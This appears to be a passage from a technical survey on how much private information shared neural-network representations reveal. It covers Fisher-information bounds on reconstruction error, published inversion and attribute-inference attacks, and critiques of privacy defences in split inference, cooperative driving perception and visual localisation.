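Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) found a minimum that depends mostly on the encoder's slopes, in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*. They assume that the encoder adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each of its outputs. Their bound has three ingredients:

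- The Jacobian J is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes.
- The Fisher information is I(x) = JᵀJ/σ². With one input and one output, it is the squared slope divided by the noise variance. A steep slope and little noise make the input easy to read off.
- The prior term is S = E[∇log π(x) ∇log π(x)ᵀ], where π is the probability density of the inputs. It measures how tightly general knowledge pins down an input before any message arrives. For independent normal inputs with variance v, it is a matrix with 1/v along the diagonal.

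If x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction and Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, their bound is

E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ d / (Tr E[I] + Tr S).

The bound includes a prior term because attackers can use what they already know about the data. An attacker who ignores the message and always submits the average image has an error equal to the variance of the data, however noisy the encoder is. An older bound without S applied only to attackers who don't use such knowledge, and in Maeng and colleagues' experiments an attacker who did use it achieved a lower error than that bound allowed.

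The new guarantee covers attackers who know the distribution of the inputs and everything about the encoder except the random noise it drew. It requires the encoder to be smooth and noisy, and the inputs to have a smooth density that fades to zero at the extremes. Ordinary networks and images do not meet these conditions, so Maeng and colleagues replaced the sharp-cornered functions in their networks with smooth ones, added noise to the outputs, and added some noise to the images to smooth the data distribution.

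Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) improve the bound in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, under much the same assumptions. Their version is

E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ (1/d) Tr((E[I] + S)⁻¹).

The old bound adds up the information over all directions in which the input can vary, then takes the reciprocal of the total. The new bound takes the reciprocal for each direction separately, then averages the results. The two bounds agree if the information is the same in every direction. Otherwise the new bound is higher, because a single well-preserved direction can dominate the total in the old one.

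### An example with two inputs

Suppose an agent holds two private numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. S is then the identity matrix. The encoder sends 10x₁ and 0.1x₂, each with independent noise of variance 1, so the Fisher information has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. The two bounds are

old: 2 / (100.01 + 2) ≈ 0.020

new: ½ (1/101 + 1/1.01) ≈ 0.500.

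Without a message, the attacker's best guess for both numbers is zero, with an average error of 1. Under the old bound, the message could have given away nearly everything, but the new bound shows that the average error must still be at least 0.5. The entropy bound of Xia and colleagues falls in between, at about 0.099.

In this case, the best possible attacker's average error exactly equals the new bound. The attacker multiplies the first output by 10/101 to estimate x₁, with a mean squared error of 1/101, or about 0.01. It multiplies the second output by 0.1/1.01 to estimate x₂, with an error of about 0.99. The average is 0.500, but the attacker knows x₁ to within about a tenth of its standard deviation and has learned almost nothing about x₂.

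An average bound guarantees nothing about one sensitive coordinate, even when no better average bound is possible. For example, if x₁ is the result of a patient's blood test and x₂ is the room temperature, the patient loses their privacy. If the two are swapped, the encoder protects the patient's privacy very well, but the bound is still 0.500.

A designer who knows which number is sensitive can bound the error for that number separately. The diagonal of the matrix (E[I] + S)⁻¹ gives a minimum error for each input, here about 0.01 and 0.99, and averaging obscures the difference. Hwang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error in any suitably smooth function of the input, which could be the sensitive number alone. Isolating the sensitive information is harder for images, because a face or a number plate can appear anywhere in the frame.

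The bounds also average over observations. This is unavoidable, because an attacker who always guesses the same photograph will be exactly right whenever that photograph is the input. Maeng and colleagues accept that the error for some inputs may be lower than the bound, and suggest calculating the Fisher information for each input before sending anything, so that the system can catch the inputs that leak most.

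### Encoders without noise

Many encoders in practice add no noise. With σ = 0 the Fisher information is infinite, and neither formula is of use as it stands. Hwang and colleagues derive a separate bound for this case. Let G = JᵀJ, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction in which E[G] is zero. These are the directions in which changing the input never changes the output. The bound is

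E‖x̂ − x‖²/d ≥ (1/d) Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹).

Nothing the attacker receives depends on these directions, so it can estimate the input along them only from prior knowledge, and S measures how well it can do so. If no such direction exists, the bound is zero.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every image. The scout's encoder turns 12,288 numbers into 64, so for any one image there are at least 12,224 independent directions in which a tiny change has no effect on the output. But a neural network is nonlinear, so these directions may differ from image to image. If every direction matters for at least some images, the guaranteed error is zero, however small the representation is.

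Measuring which directions an encoder ignores is also imprecise. Hwang and colleagues treat a direction as ignored if its eigenvalue is less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. When they raised this threshold to a hundredth, attacks achieved errors below the supposed minimum. Treating only directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero as ignored was always safe but made the bound very loose. The figures for noise-free networks are therefore good estimates rather than strict guarantees.

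### Results on digits and photographs

Both groups tested their bounds on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Samuelson used, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When Maeng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images, no attack they tried beat the bound on either dataset, but when they reduced it to 0.01, an attack beat the bound on CIFAR-10. They suspect the cause was the estimate of S, which has to come from a model trained on the data. So for real images, even the bound for noisy encoders depends on how well someone has estimated the attacker's prior knowledge.

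The noise also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on where the designer splits the network. Maeng and colleagues used a classifier that scored 92.70 per cent on CIFAR-10 without protection. They added enough noise to reduce the Fisher information to 0.1 per input number, compared with about 50 in the example above. When the sender ran only the first layer, accuracy fell to 10.70 per cent, barely better than random guessing among the ten classes. Training the network to cope with the noise and compressing its output raised this to 74.44 per cent. With the same measures and a much later split, accuracy was 92.35 per cent. Differentially private noise reduced accuracy far more in their comparison.

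Hwang and colleagues tested linear encoders and networks split early, midway and late. With their chosen threshold, no attack beat the new bounds. On artificial Gaussian data, the best possible attack matched the bound exactly, and for linear encoders on real images, the bound was reasonably close to what attackers achieved. The old bound was far too low whenever the encoder had fewer outputs than inputs.

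For trained networks split midway or late, the attackers' errors were often well above even the new bound. Hwang and colleagues leave open whether deep encoders hide more than anyone has proved or the attacks were not good enough. A designer who relies on this gap is assuming that future attacks will do no better than those tried so far.

They also measured how far the bound falls when an attacker with only prior knowledge sees the representation. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions had little recognisable content when the bound fell by about 1 per cent. On MNIST, some digits, especially 7, 1 and 0, were still recognisable when it fell by only half a per cent.

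An attacker needs very little information to redraw a digit. Hwang and colleagues averaged the training images of each digit and found that the average 7 looks surprisingly like most individual 7s. An attacker who knows only which of the ten digits an image shows (log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits) can submit that digit's average as its reconstruction. Photographs are different because subjects such as cats vary so much that the average image resembles none of them.

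Any encoder that lets a recipient read the digit must pass on those 3.3 bits. A recipient can identify the digit from Samuelson's two numbers 98.61 per cent of the time, so this reconstruction is possible in almost every case, even if no one can invert the encoder exactly. The two numbers may still hide the individual handwriting. Hwang and colleagues warn that if a paper reports high accuracy on MNIST and no reconstruction even at this level, its attack was probably too weak.

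## How observations and private facts are recovered from representations

A mathematical bound limits what any attacker could ever recover from a representation, while an attack shows what someone can recover today. A successful attack proves that the representation leaks information, but an attack may fail only because its method was poor.

Attackers who want to recover the whole image usually train a decoder, search for an image that has the same representation, or restrict that search to images a generative model can produce.

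### Training a decoder

An attacker who can run images through the encoder E, but cannot see its weights, can proceed as follows:

1. Collect n public images x₁, …, xₙ similar to those the victim's camera records.
2. Run each image through the encoder and keep the result, zᵢ = E(xᵢ).
3. Train a decoder D to make the average squared error, (1/n) Σ ‖D(zᵢ) − xᵢ‖², as small as possible.
4. Apply D to the victim's representation.

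Matched pairs from any other source would also work. Training takes a while but happens only once. The trained decoder turns each new representation into an image in a single pass, as *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) points out.

Images from such a decoder are often blurred because it is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a representation leaves two number plates equally likely, and the squared distance between their images is s. If the decoder outputs the average of the two images, an unreadable grey overlap, its error is s/4 whichever plate is correct. If it picks one plate, its error is zero or s with equal probability, an average of s/2. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards the average, so blur shows roughly where the representation doesn't determine the image.

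### Searching for a matching image

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can manage without any training images. Given the victim's representation z, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

d(E(x), z) + λR(x).

Here d is the distance between two representations, R is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The attacker starts with random pixels, encodes them and measures the distance to z. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter that distance. The attacker then adjusts all the pixels to reduce the distance and repeats the process many times.

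The penalty is needed because very different images can have almost the same representation, and many of them look like static. A common choice for R is total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images.

### Restricting the search with a generative model

A generative model captures what images look like much better than a smoothness penalty does. If G is a network that turns a vector w into a realistic image, the attacker can search over w instead of over pixels, minimising d(E(G(w)), z), so that every candidate G(w) resembles a photograph. This attack requires the encoder's weights and a generator trained on suitable images.

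Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, use a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. They guide it towards the victim's image:

1. From the current noisy image, the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will be.
2. The attacker runs this estimate through the encoder and measures its distance to z.
3. The attacker calculates which change to the noisy image would reduce the distance, and steers the next step in that direction.
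4. The attacker adds a little noise back and repeats the step several times before moving on.

In terms of probability, the attack looks for images that are likely given z, and

p(x | z) ∝ p(z | x) · p(x).

The first factor measures how well an image fits the representation. The second, which comes from the generative model, measures how plausible the image is regardless of the representation. A detail in the final image may come from either factor.

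### From studying networks to attacking them

Researchers first reconstructed images from the internal features of image networks to understand how the networks worked. In 2015 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi searched for images whose features matched those of a photograph, and found that several layers of an image classifier kept photographically accurate information. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox soon trained decoders to do the reconstruction, and recovered colours and rough outlines even from a classifier's final output.

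In 2019, Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee turned both methods into attacks on what is now usually called split inference, which divides a network between a device and a server as split learning does, but to run it rather than train it. They considered attackers who had the weights, attackers who could only query the encoder, and attackers who had neither the weights nor query access and so had to build a substitute encoder first.

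Dario Pasquini, Giuseppe Ateniese and Massimo Bernaschi described a more aggressive attack against split learning in 2021. A malicious server first trains an encoder and a matching decoder on public data. It then replaces the gradients the data owner expects with ones that push the owner's encoder to produce representations like those from the server's encoder. Once the representations are similar enough, the server's decoder can reconstruct the private data from them, even though the owner follows the protocol and never sends a raw record. An honest-but-curious server could not carry out this attack because it requires sending false gradients.

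### Recovering photographs from deep layers

Lei and colleagues tested a common assumption among practitioners that the deeper layers of a network are safer to share because the network has processed the image more by then. They tested public encoders that many applications use unchanged, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The attacker was a server that had the encoders' weights. The test images were 30 photographs, ten each from collections of everyday scenes, faces and labelled objects.

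The table gives results for a 12-layer version of CLIP. The score is MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. The two diffusion columns differ only in the generative model. One uses Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, and the other uses a model trained only on pictures of bedrooms.

| Layer shared | Search, 2019 method | Search, 2021 method | Diffusion, general model | Diffusion, bedroom model | Trained decoder |
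|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

Every attack is less accurate on deeper layers, but the better ones still work. At the last layer, the diffusion attack scored 0.76 on DINOv2 and 0.52 on a convolutional version of CLIP. Because the test used only 30 images, small differences between scores could be due to chance, but the large ones probably aren't.

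Hwang and colleagues left open whether deep encoders hide more than their bounds guarantee or whether the attacks were too weak. For CLIP's last layer, the 2021 search was too weak. Someone who had tested the layer with that search would have found a score of 0.26 and might well have called the layer safe.

A deep layer need not be small, which also helps the attacker. This version of CLIP divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches and describes each with 768 numbers at every layer. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the image contains.

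### What the attacker's generative model guesses

At CLIP's last layer, the trained decoder scored higher than the diffusion attack on structure, 0.74 against 0.67. The diffusion attack did better on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. It scored 0.19, and the decoder scored 0.36.

As in the example of the two number plates, when the representation does not determine a detail, the decoder produces a blur and the diffusion model produces one sharp possibility. The decoder's result suggests that the representation supplies the overall layout of the scene. Some of the crisp texture in the diffusion images is probably invented. Even the decoder's output is partly guesswork, since the decoder learned what photographs look like from half of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

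The bedroom column supports the same conclusion. At layers 0 and 3, the attacker's choice of generative model hardly affects the score, so the representation must determine almost all of the reconstruction. At layer 12, the score falls from 0.67 with the general model to 0.40 with the bedroom-only model. This fall probably overstates how much of the reconstruction came from the general model rather than the representation, because the bedroom-only model removes the general model's help and also biases the search towards bedrooms.

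Unusual images are another good test because an attacker cannot guess them from general knowledge. Lei and colleagues' attack reconstructed the scenes in aerial photographs, including when it started from the output of a decoder trained on ImageNet.

An attacker without the original image can run the diffusion attack several times from different starting noise and compare the results. If the text on a number plate varies between runs, the attacker has learned little more than that the scene contains a plate. Text that stays the same may come from information in the representation, but it can also result from the generative model's bias toward certain outputs.

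A reconstruction may show a sharp, convincing face that belongs to nobody, or to someone who was not in the original image. In that case, the person who was in the image has lost little privacy, but someone who resembles the reconstructed face could face consequences if mistaken for the person observed.

### Decoders for frozen encoders

Some of the best evidence about inversion comes from research on image generation rather than from attacks. A representation autoencoder combines an existing encoder, which stays frozen, with a decoder trained to turn the encoder's representations back into images. Its designers need a good decoder to generate images.

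In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) dispute the belief that encoders trained to capture meaning cannot support faithful reconstruction. They trained decoders for three frozen encoders, including DINOv2, and all three reconstructed images better than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was trained for reconstruction. The smallest version of DINOv2 did nearly as well as the larger ones.

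Their measure, rFID, is not ideal for judging privacy because it compares the statistics of a whole set of reconstructions with those of the originals. A decoder that gave everyone a realistic but wrong face could therefore score well.

Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, also report PSNR, which compares each reconstruction with its original. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, in decibels. The standard method, which decodes only the encoder's final layer, reached 18.93 dB. Decoding the sum of the outputs of the last 23 layers of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, reached 27.03 dB. The typical error per pixel value fell from about 11 per cent of the full range to about 4.5 per cent. The sum has the same number of entries as the final layer, so a message containing it would be no larger.

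Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* that the five shallowest layers contribute most to PSNR. An agent that sends only its final layer therefore reveals less fine detail than one that mixes in earlier layers.

But designers have a reason to include earlier layers. Singh and colleagues also trained a world model to predict what a moving robot's camera would see up to 16 seconds ahead. When the model used only the final layer, details such as the number of windows on a building changed from one predicted frame to the next. In this case, adding earlier layers made the representation easier to invert but also reduced the error in the predicted video, measured by a score called FVD, from 312 to 106.

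The decoder's training matters as much as the choice of layer. Du and colleagues found that leaving out one shallow layer lowered a standard decoder's reconstruction quality by up to 3 dB, and leaving out more ruined the picture. A decoder they trained on random subsets of layers lost less than 0.5 dB when one layer was missing, and still produced a coherent picture from a single intermediate layer. The remaining layers therefore still contained information about the image that the standard decoder could not use.

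Singh and colleagues report that training the decoder on additional images, such as pictures of text, can also improve reconstruction with the encoder frozen. An attacker interested in letters or number plates would presumably do the same. A decoder trained on general photographs may fail to recover text that a decoder with this extra training could recover.

### Compression and predictive encoders

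The encoders discussed so far produce about as many numbers as they take in, but agents with limited bandwidth compress what they share. *VideoRAE* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to compress the features from frozen video encoders, along with a decoder to rebuild the video. Each clip had 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, or 3,145,728 numbers.

One of the encoders, V-JEPA 2, is a joint-embedding predictive model, which learns to predict representations instead of pixels. The other, VideoMAEv2, learned by filling in hidden pixels. When their features were compressed to 65,536 numbers per clip, one for every 48 in the original, reconstructions reached a PSNR of 32.14 dB from V-JEPA 2 and 33.64 dB from VideoMAEv2. WAN2.1-VAE, an existing autoencoder trained for reconstruction, reached 35.70 dB with the same number of values.

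Training without reconstruction thus made recovery somewhat less accurate. The typical pixel errors for the three results are about 2.5, 2.1 and 1.6 per cent of the full range, all too small to give confidence that a face in the video would be hidden.

When Xie and colleagues compressed V-JEPA 2's features four times as much, PSNR fell only to 30.40 dB. The clip then had 192 times as many numbers as its representation, the same ratio as for the scout's image and message. But the comparison favors the attacker, because successive video frames repeat one another, which makes a clip easier to compress than a single image. The compressing network also used both shallow and deep layers, and was trained to keep what the decoder needed. Compression trained only for an agent's task could lose far more of the image.

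In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a joint-embedding world model from scratch on camera images of simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block across a table. The model represents each image with 192 numbers and was not trained to reconstruct images. A separately trained decoder still recovered the visual scene from those numbers. When the decoder worked from the model's predictions of future frames, it partly lost finer details such as the angle of a robot's gripper.

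*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) repeated the exercise in two other simulated environments. As the decoder trained, its reconstruction of one image it had not trained on kept improving. An attacker who stopped training early would have underestimated how much the representation revealed.

Recovery is easy in simulated scenes like these because the positions and angles of a few objects describe nearly everything in the picture, and 192 numbers are more than enough to encode them. A street full of people contains far more detail that a small vector could omit, so these results provide little evidence about whether 192 numbers would preserve a stranger's face.

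A predictive encoder may omit details that don't help it predict. Maes and colleagues measured their model's prediction error when something in the scene changed abruptly. The error rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, but much less when an object changed colour, and the latter increase was not statistically significant. This suggests that the representation holds less information about colour than about position, though they did not test this directly. If so, sharing the representation would expose a person's location more than the colour of their coat.

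### Keeping the encoder secret

Most of these attacks require the encoder's weights, permission to query it, or a supply of matched pairs. Keeping the encoder secret might therefore protect against an outsider who steals a store of representations. It cannot protect against a teammate who has the same encoder, and it helps little if the encoder is a public model such as DINOv2.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text. The attacker has a stolen collection of embeddings, one vector per text, but knows nothing about the encoder that produced them and cannot query it. The attacker has none of the original texts and knows only that they are in English, but does have a different encoder.

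Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from the unknown encoder into the attacker's. Training combines several requirements:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable, to a network trained to spot the difference, from vectors the attacker's own encoder produces.
- Translating a vector into the other encoder's space and back should return the original.
- Two vectors that are similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

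This can work because good text encoders place texts with similar meanings close together, so the arrangement is much the same across encoders. Matching two encoders is a little like matching two maps of a country without place names, using only the shape of the coast and the spacing of the towns.

On text similar to the training data, Jha and colleagues found that 82 to 100 per cent of translated vectors, depending on the pair of encoders, were closer to the correct vector than to any other in a batch of 8,192. The attack needs many stolen vectors. For one pair of encoders, accuracy was 92 per cent with a million, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

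The attacker then tried to infer information about the texts. For medical records, the attacker compared each translated vector with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and chose the ten closest. When the two encoders were built on different underlying networks, these ten included a correct description for 9 to 36 per cent of records, compared with 3 to 20 per cent without translation and 76 to 100 per cent if the attacker had known the right encoder.

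An attempt to recover emails also had mixed results. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that the recovered text revealed something about up to 80 per cent of the 50 emails tested. The recovered wording was rough. For example, the attacker obtained a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement" from a message about an expense report awaiting approval.

Secrecy therefore makes the attacker's work harder but doesn't make the representations safe. It is uncertain how well this carries over to robots. Zhang and colleagues could translate between two predictive image encoders with a single matrix, but they needed paired observations to find it. Jha and colleagues needed no pairs, but they worked with texts, each represented by a single vector. Even with CLIP, which handles both text and images, their success rate on texts ranged from almost nothing to 72 per cent. Training was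 also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

### Learning a private fact without the image

An attacker who wants to know only a person's age or identity can skip the image. It collects images for which it knows the private fact aᵢ, encodes them, and trains a classifier c to minimise

(1/n) Σ loss(c(E(xᵢ)), aᵢ).

The attacker then applies the classifier to the victim's representation. This requires the same access as training a decoder, plus the labels, but the attacker has to recover much less information. For example, whether someone is wearing glasses is a single bit, which a representation can keep even if it loses most of the image.

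The gender classifier that Song and Shmatikov studied also learned to recognise race and identity, an effect they call overlearning. A plausible reason is that features such as the shape of a jaw or a hairline help to tell men from women but also vary with age and between individuals, so a network that measures them for one task also captures information useful for the others. Song and Shmatikov concluded that overlearning defeats the protection people expect from splitting a network between a device and a server. They also showed that someone could repurpose an overlearned model for a task its designers never intended.

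General-purpose encoders keep even more information, because their designers want them to serve many tasks. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, on features from DINOv2, which had learned without labels. The classifier picked the correct category out of ImageNet's 1,000 for 84.5 per cent of images. A linear classifier trained on features from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder was correct for only about 8 per cent.

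Despite the low figure, the autoencoder's representation contains the image's category, but in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. The autoencoder's own decoder rebuilds the image well, so an attacker could decode the representation and then classify the result.

A stronger classifier may also succeed without decoding. Maes and colleagues estimated the block's angle from their 192-number representations. A linear model's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, while a small neural network's had a correlation of 0.99 and about one-ninth of the squared error.

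### Why a failed reconstruction proves little

Designers often show blurred reconstructions as evidence that a representation is private. *Privacy-Preserving Image Acquisition Using Trainable Optical Kernel* (2021) describes a camera whose optics alter the image before the sensor records it, to hide attributes such as gender. The paper reports an attack that reconstructed faces from the sensor's output using a decoder like that of Dosovitskiy and Brox. In most cases, the person's gender was not recognisable in the reconstruction. This is encouraging, but a classifier trained directly on the sensor's output would be a stricter test, because the decoder could miss a cue that affects only a few pixels.

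Even a poor reconstruction can reveal a private fact. *Robust Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Ouaari, Ünal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method for training encoders to resist reconstruction. Its developers warned that an attacker might still infer a person's ethnicity from the skin colour in a reconstructed image, even though the image did not match the original.

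Ouaari and colleagues propose that hospitals train autoencoders on their own data and share the combined outputs of all the encoder's layers. They say this works while "guaranteeing total privacy of the data", because recipients do not learn the data's original shape, its distribution or whether it consists of images or tables.

This argument does not account for the attacks above. The scheme allows other institutions to receive the encoder so that they can use the finished model, and any of them could then produce as many matched pairs as it needed to train a decoder. The shared encoding also includes the encoder's early layers. If these behave like the shallow layers of DINOv3, images are easiest to rebuild from them.

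Testing for one particular secret is more informative than looking at reconstructions. Suppose the scout's operator wants to show that nobody can tell from the 64 numbers which of two residents is in the corridor. The operator could photograph both residents many times in different parts of the building, encode the photographs and train several kinds of classifier on the encodings to identify the resident. If none of them did better than chance on new photographs, that would be fairly good evidence for those two residents, though a better classifier might still succeed.

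## What robots and vehicles reveal when they share representations

In cooperative perception, a car combines its own view of the road with feature maps that nearby cars broadcast. Systems based on cameras usually send bird's-eye-view features, and the exchange works roughly like this:

1. The sender's encoder turns its camera images into features.
2. Another part of the network moves the features onto a grid seen from above, with several numbers in each cell.
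3. The sender broadcasts the grid along with its own position and heading.
4. The receiver rotates and shifts the grid to line up with its own, a step that *GLST* (2026) describes.
5. The receiver's fusion module merges the grids, and a final network turns the result into detected vehicles or a labelled map.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) describes a set-up in which every vehicle has the same encoder, fusion module and final network. Any participant can therefore train a decoder on images from its own cameras.

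Some systems save bandwidth by sending only part of the grid. Where2comm, which *GLST* uses as its example, selects the regions that matter most for perception. This reduces the total information shared, but the cells it sends are presumably the ones that contain cars and pedestrians.

### Recovering camera images from a feature map

*Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* provides the most direct test on cooperating cars. The attacker is a malicious car that receives the features. The cars use CoBEVT, which produces a labelled map of the road. The data comes from OPV2V, a collection of simulated drives in which several cars record the same traffic.

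The attacker trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the sender's front camera using a shared feature map. Training minimises the average absolute error per pixel, plus a smaller penalty for differences in content, measured by a separate image network.

As a defence, each sender passes its feature map through a small "hiding network" before broadcasting it. This network has six layers and about 214,000 parameters, and its output is the same size as its input. It trains in competition with the decoder. If L_Rec is the decoder's reconstruction error and L_Coop is the error of the road map, the decoder tries to make L_Rec small while the hiding network minimises

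L_Coop − λL_Rec.

The hiding network is trained to keep the map accurate and make the reconstruction bad, and λ sets the balance between these goals. The cars' fusion and map networks train at the same time so they learn to use the altered features.

| Measure | Original features | After the hiding network |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (lower is more private) | 13.44 dB | 12.89 dB |
| SSIM (lower is more private) | 0.352 | 0.347 |
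| FID (higher is more private) | 281.5 | 378.1 |
| Accuracy of the road map (IoU) | 57.29% | 57.28% |
| Processing time | 158.75 ms | 174.23 ms |

SSIM is a single-scale version of MS-SSIM. FID, like rFID, compares whole sets of images. IoU is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

The paper concludes that the hiding network conceals visual content well with almost no loss of accuracy. The claim about accuracy has good support, since the road map is as accurate as before, but the evidence for concealment is much weaker.

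Two of the three image measures barely changed. The change in PSNR means that the typical error per pixel value rose from about 21 to 23 per cent of the full range. FID rose by a third, but this can happen when the reconstructions look less like photographs in general, even if each one still reveals the same facts about its scene.

The reconstructions were also coarse before the defence. If the pixel values in an image have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, a blank picture of the right average brightness scores 12 dB. The attack on unprotected features scored 13.44 dB, which may be little better. Yet the paper reports clear visual details in its sample reconstructions, so this score is evidently a poor guide to whether someone could track a car by its type and colour. Training a classifier to recognise police cars from the features, before and after hiding, would test that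 risk directly.

Coarse images can still identify people. *Collaborative Intelligence* (2021) points out that the shape of someone's head or the silhouette of their haircut may be enough, even without facial detail.

The protected scores also appear to come from the decoder that trained against the hiding network. The paper describes no attacker who trained a new decoder after the hiding network was finished. If a hiding network only reversed the sign of every number, the old decoder would produce nonsense and the retrained map network would work as well as ever, but a new decoder would recover the images as well as before. The real hiding network may do more than this, but we can't tell how much more from the published scores. Every car has to run the hiding network to take part, so any of them could collect pairs of images and hiding-network outputs to train a new decoder.

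### What raw images would add

Raw camera images reveal where the camera was. Liu and colleagues took 183 streams of ten images each from OPV2V and gave them to VGGT, a network that works out the 3D layout of a scene from ordinary pictures. VGGT recovered the camera's position and direction for all 183, in under a tenth of a second per image, while COLMAP, an older method, did so for 43.

Sharing features instead of raw data still reveals the sender's position, because the receiver needs it to line up the grids. Liu and colleagues expect cars to send their positions under changing pseudonyms. Sharing raw data weakens that protection, because sensor noise and driving patterns can identify the same vehicle long after its pseudonym has changed. Feature maps may lose some of the sensor noise, which would be an advantage, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

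Their simulations also show how easily a receiver can match messages to the cars it sees around it. They ran all 73 OPV2V scenes 50 times each and had the senders misreport their positions. When the reported positions were 12 metres off, about the width of four lanes, the receiver still matched roughly three quarters of the senders to the right vehicles. The receiver used only positions to do this, so a car that sends features under a pseudonym is exposed in the same way.

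### Laser scans

Researchers have sometimes regarded laser scanners as more private than cameras because they record points in space, not colours. *Collaborative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists partial protection of faces and number plates among their advantages. In *ConcreTizer*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed laser scans from the features computed from them, although those features had seemed even safer than the scans.

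The four researchers were overturning their own earlier result. In 2023 they and a colleague had tried to invert such features, failed, and taken the failure as evidence that the features were safe to share. They had failed because their attack was badly designed.

The encoder divides space into small boxes called voxels. A voxel with points in it holds their coordinates, and an empty one holds three zeros. The 2023 decoder was trained to predict these coordinates by minimising squared error, but three zeros could mean an empty voxel or a point at the origin. The encoder's layers also spread values from occupied voxels into their empty neighbours. Since empty voxels far outnumber occupied ones, the decoder reduced its error most by putting nearly all its points near the origin.

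*ConcreTizer* instead predicts which voxels contained anything and places a point at the centre of each. It also inverts the encoder one block at a time, removing falsely filled voxels at each stage so that they don't spread.

Kim and colleagues tested both attacks on 3,769 scenes from KITTI, a dataset recorded on real drives. They scored the results by F1, which is 1 if every recovered point lies within 15 centimetres of a real one and vice versa. For the deepest layer, the old attack scored 0.13 and the new one 0.92. Standard object detectors found nothing in the old attack's scans, but on the new attack's scans they reached 75 to 87 per cent of their accuracy on the originals.

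A scan restored this well shows where cars and pedestrians were. It is less clear whether anyone could recognise a person from it, because these tests measured shapes and detections, not identity.

Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the encoder's parameters, and say that keeping them secret can prevent the attack. Cooperating cars cannot keep the parameters secret if they all carry the same encoder. Distorting the data did not work well either. Rotating the scans by one degree cut a detector's accuracy from 81.8 to 38.4 but raised the attack's reconstruction error by only about half.

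### Features sent to find a location

A robot or phone can find its location by sending features of its camera image to a server, which compares them with a 3D map. These features are usually local descriptors, vectors that each describe the patch of image around a distinctive spot called a keypoint. The device computes up to a few thousand descriptors per image.

Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues (2019) showed in *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* that someone with a structure-from-motion map can turn it back into pictures. They recovered views of landmarks and ordinary rooms, including the textures in bathrooms and bedrooms. Designers have since tried to hide either the keypoints' positions or the descriptors' content.

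*DescOver* (Kocour, Sattler and colleagues, 2026) tested the extreme case of hiding positions, in which the attacker receives only shuffled descriptors. The attack works because patches around neighbouring keypoints overlap. Two descriptors that partly describe the same pixels contain clues about the distance and direction between their keypoints. A transformer trained on public images uses these clues to place all the keypoints at once, and another network then reconstructs the image.

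With one widely used type of descriptor, the typical keypoint ended up 4 pixels from its true position in images 512 pixels long. The researchers then reconstructed 200 portraits. A face recognition system found a face in 198 of them and matched 98 per cent to the right person among the 200 originals. When the researchers put the same descriptors in random positions, the system found no faces.

Text was much harder to recover. Two language models could read about half the words on a set of printed forms from true positions, but only 15 and 2 per cent from recovered positions. If the scout in the building sent descriptors like these, it might well expose the person in the corridor but not the name on the letter.

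Sending fewer descriptors reduced the leak. On street images, Kocour and colleagues recovered 56 per cent of the objects from 5,000 descriptors but only 10 per cent from 64, no better than from random positions. With 64 descriptors, the server could still accurately locate 72 per cent of the daytime images, compared with 88 per cent with all the descriptors.

In 2022, Tony Ng and colleagues published NinjaDesc, which changes the descriptors themselves by training them in competition with a network that reconstructs images, much like the hiding network for cars. According to Kocour and colleagues, later work could still invert the protected descriptors. The cars' hiding network might resist attacks better, but this precedent is a good reason to test it against a new attacker.

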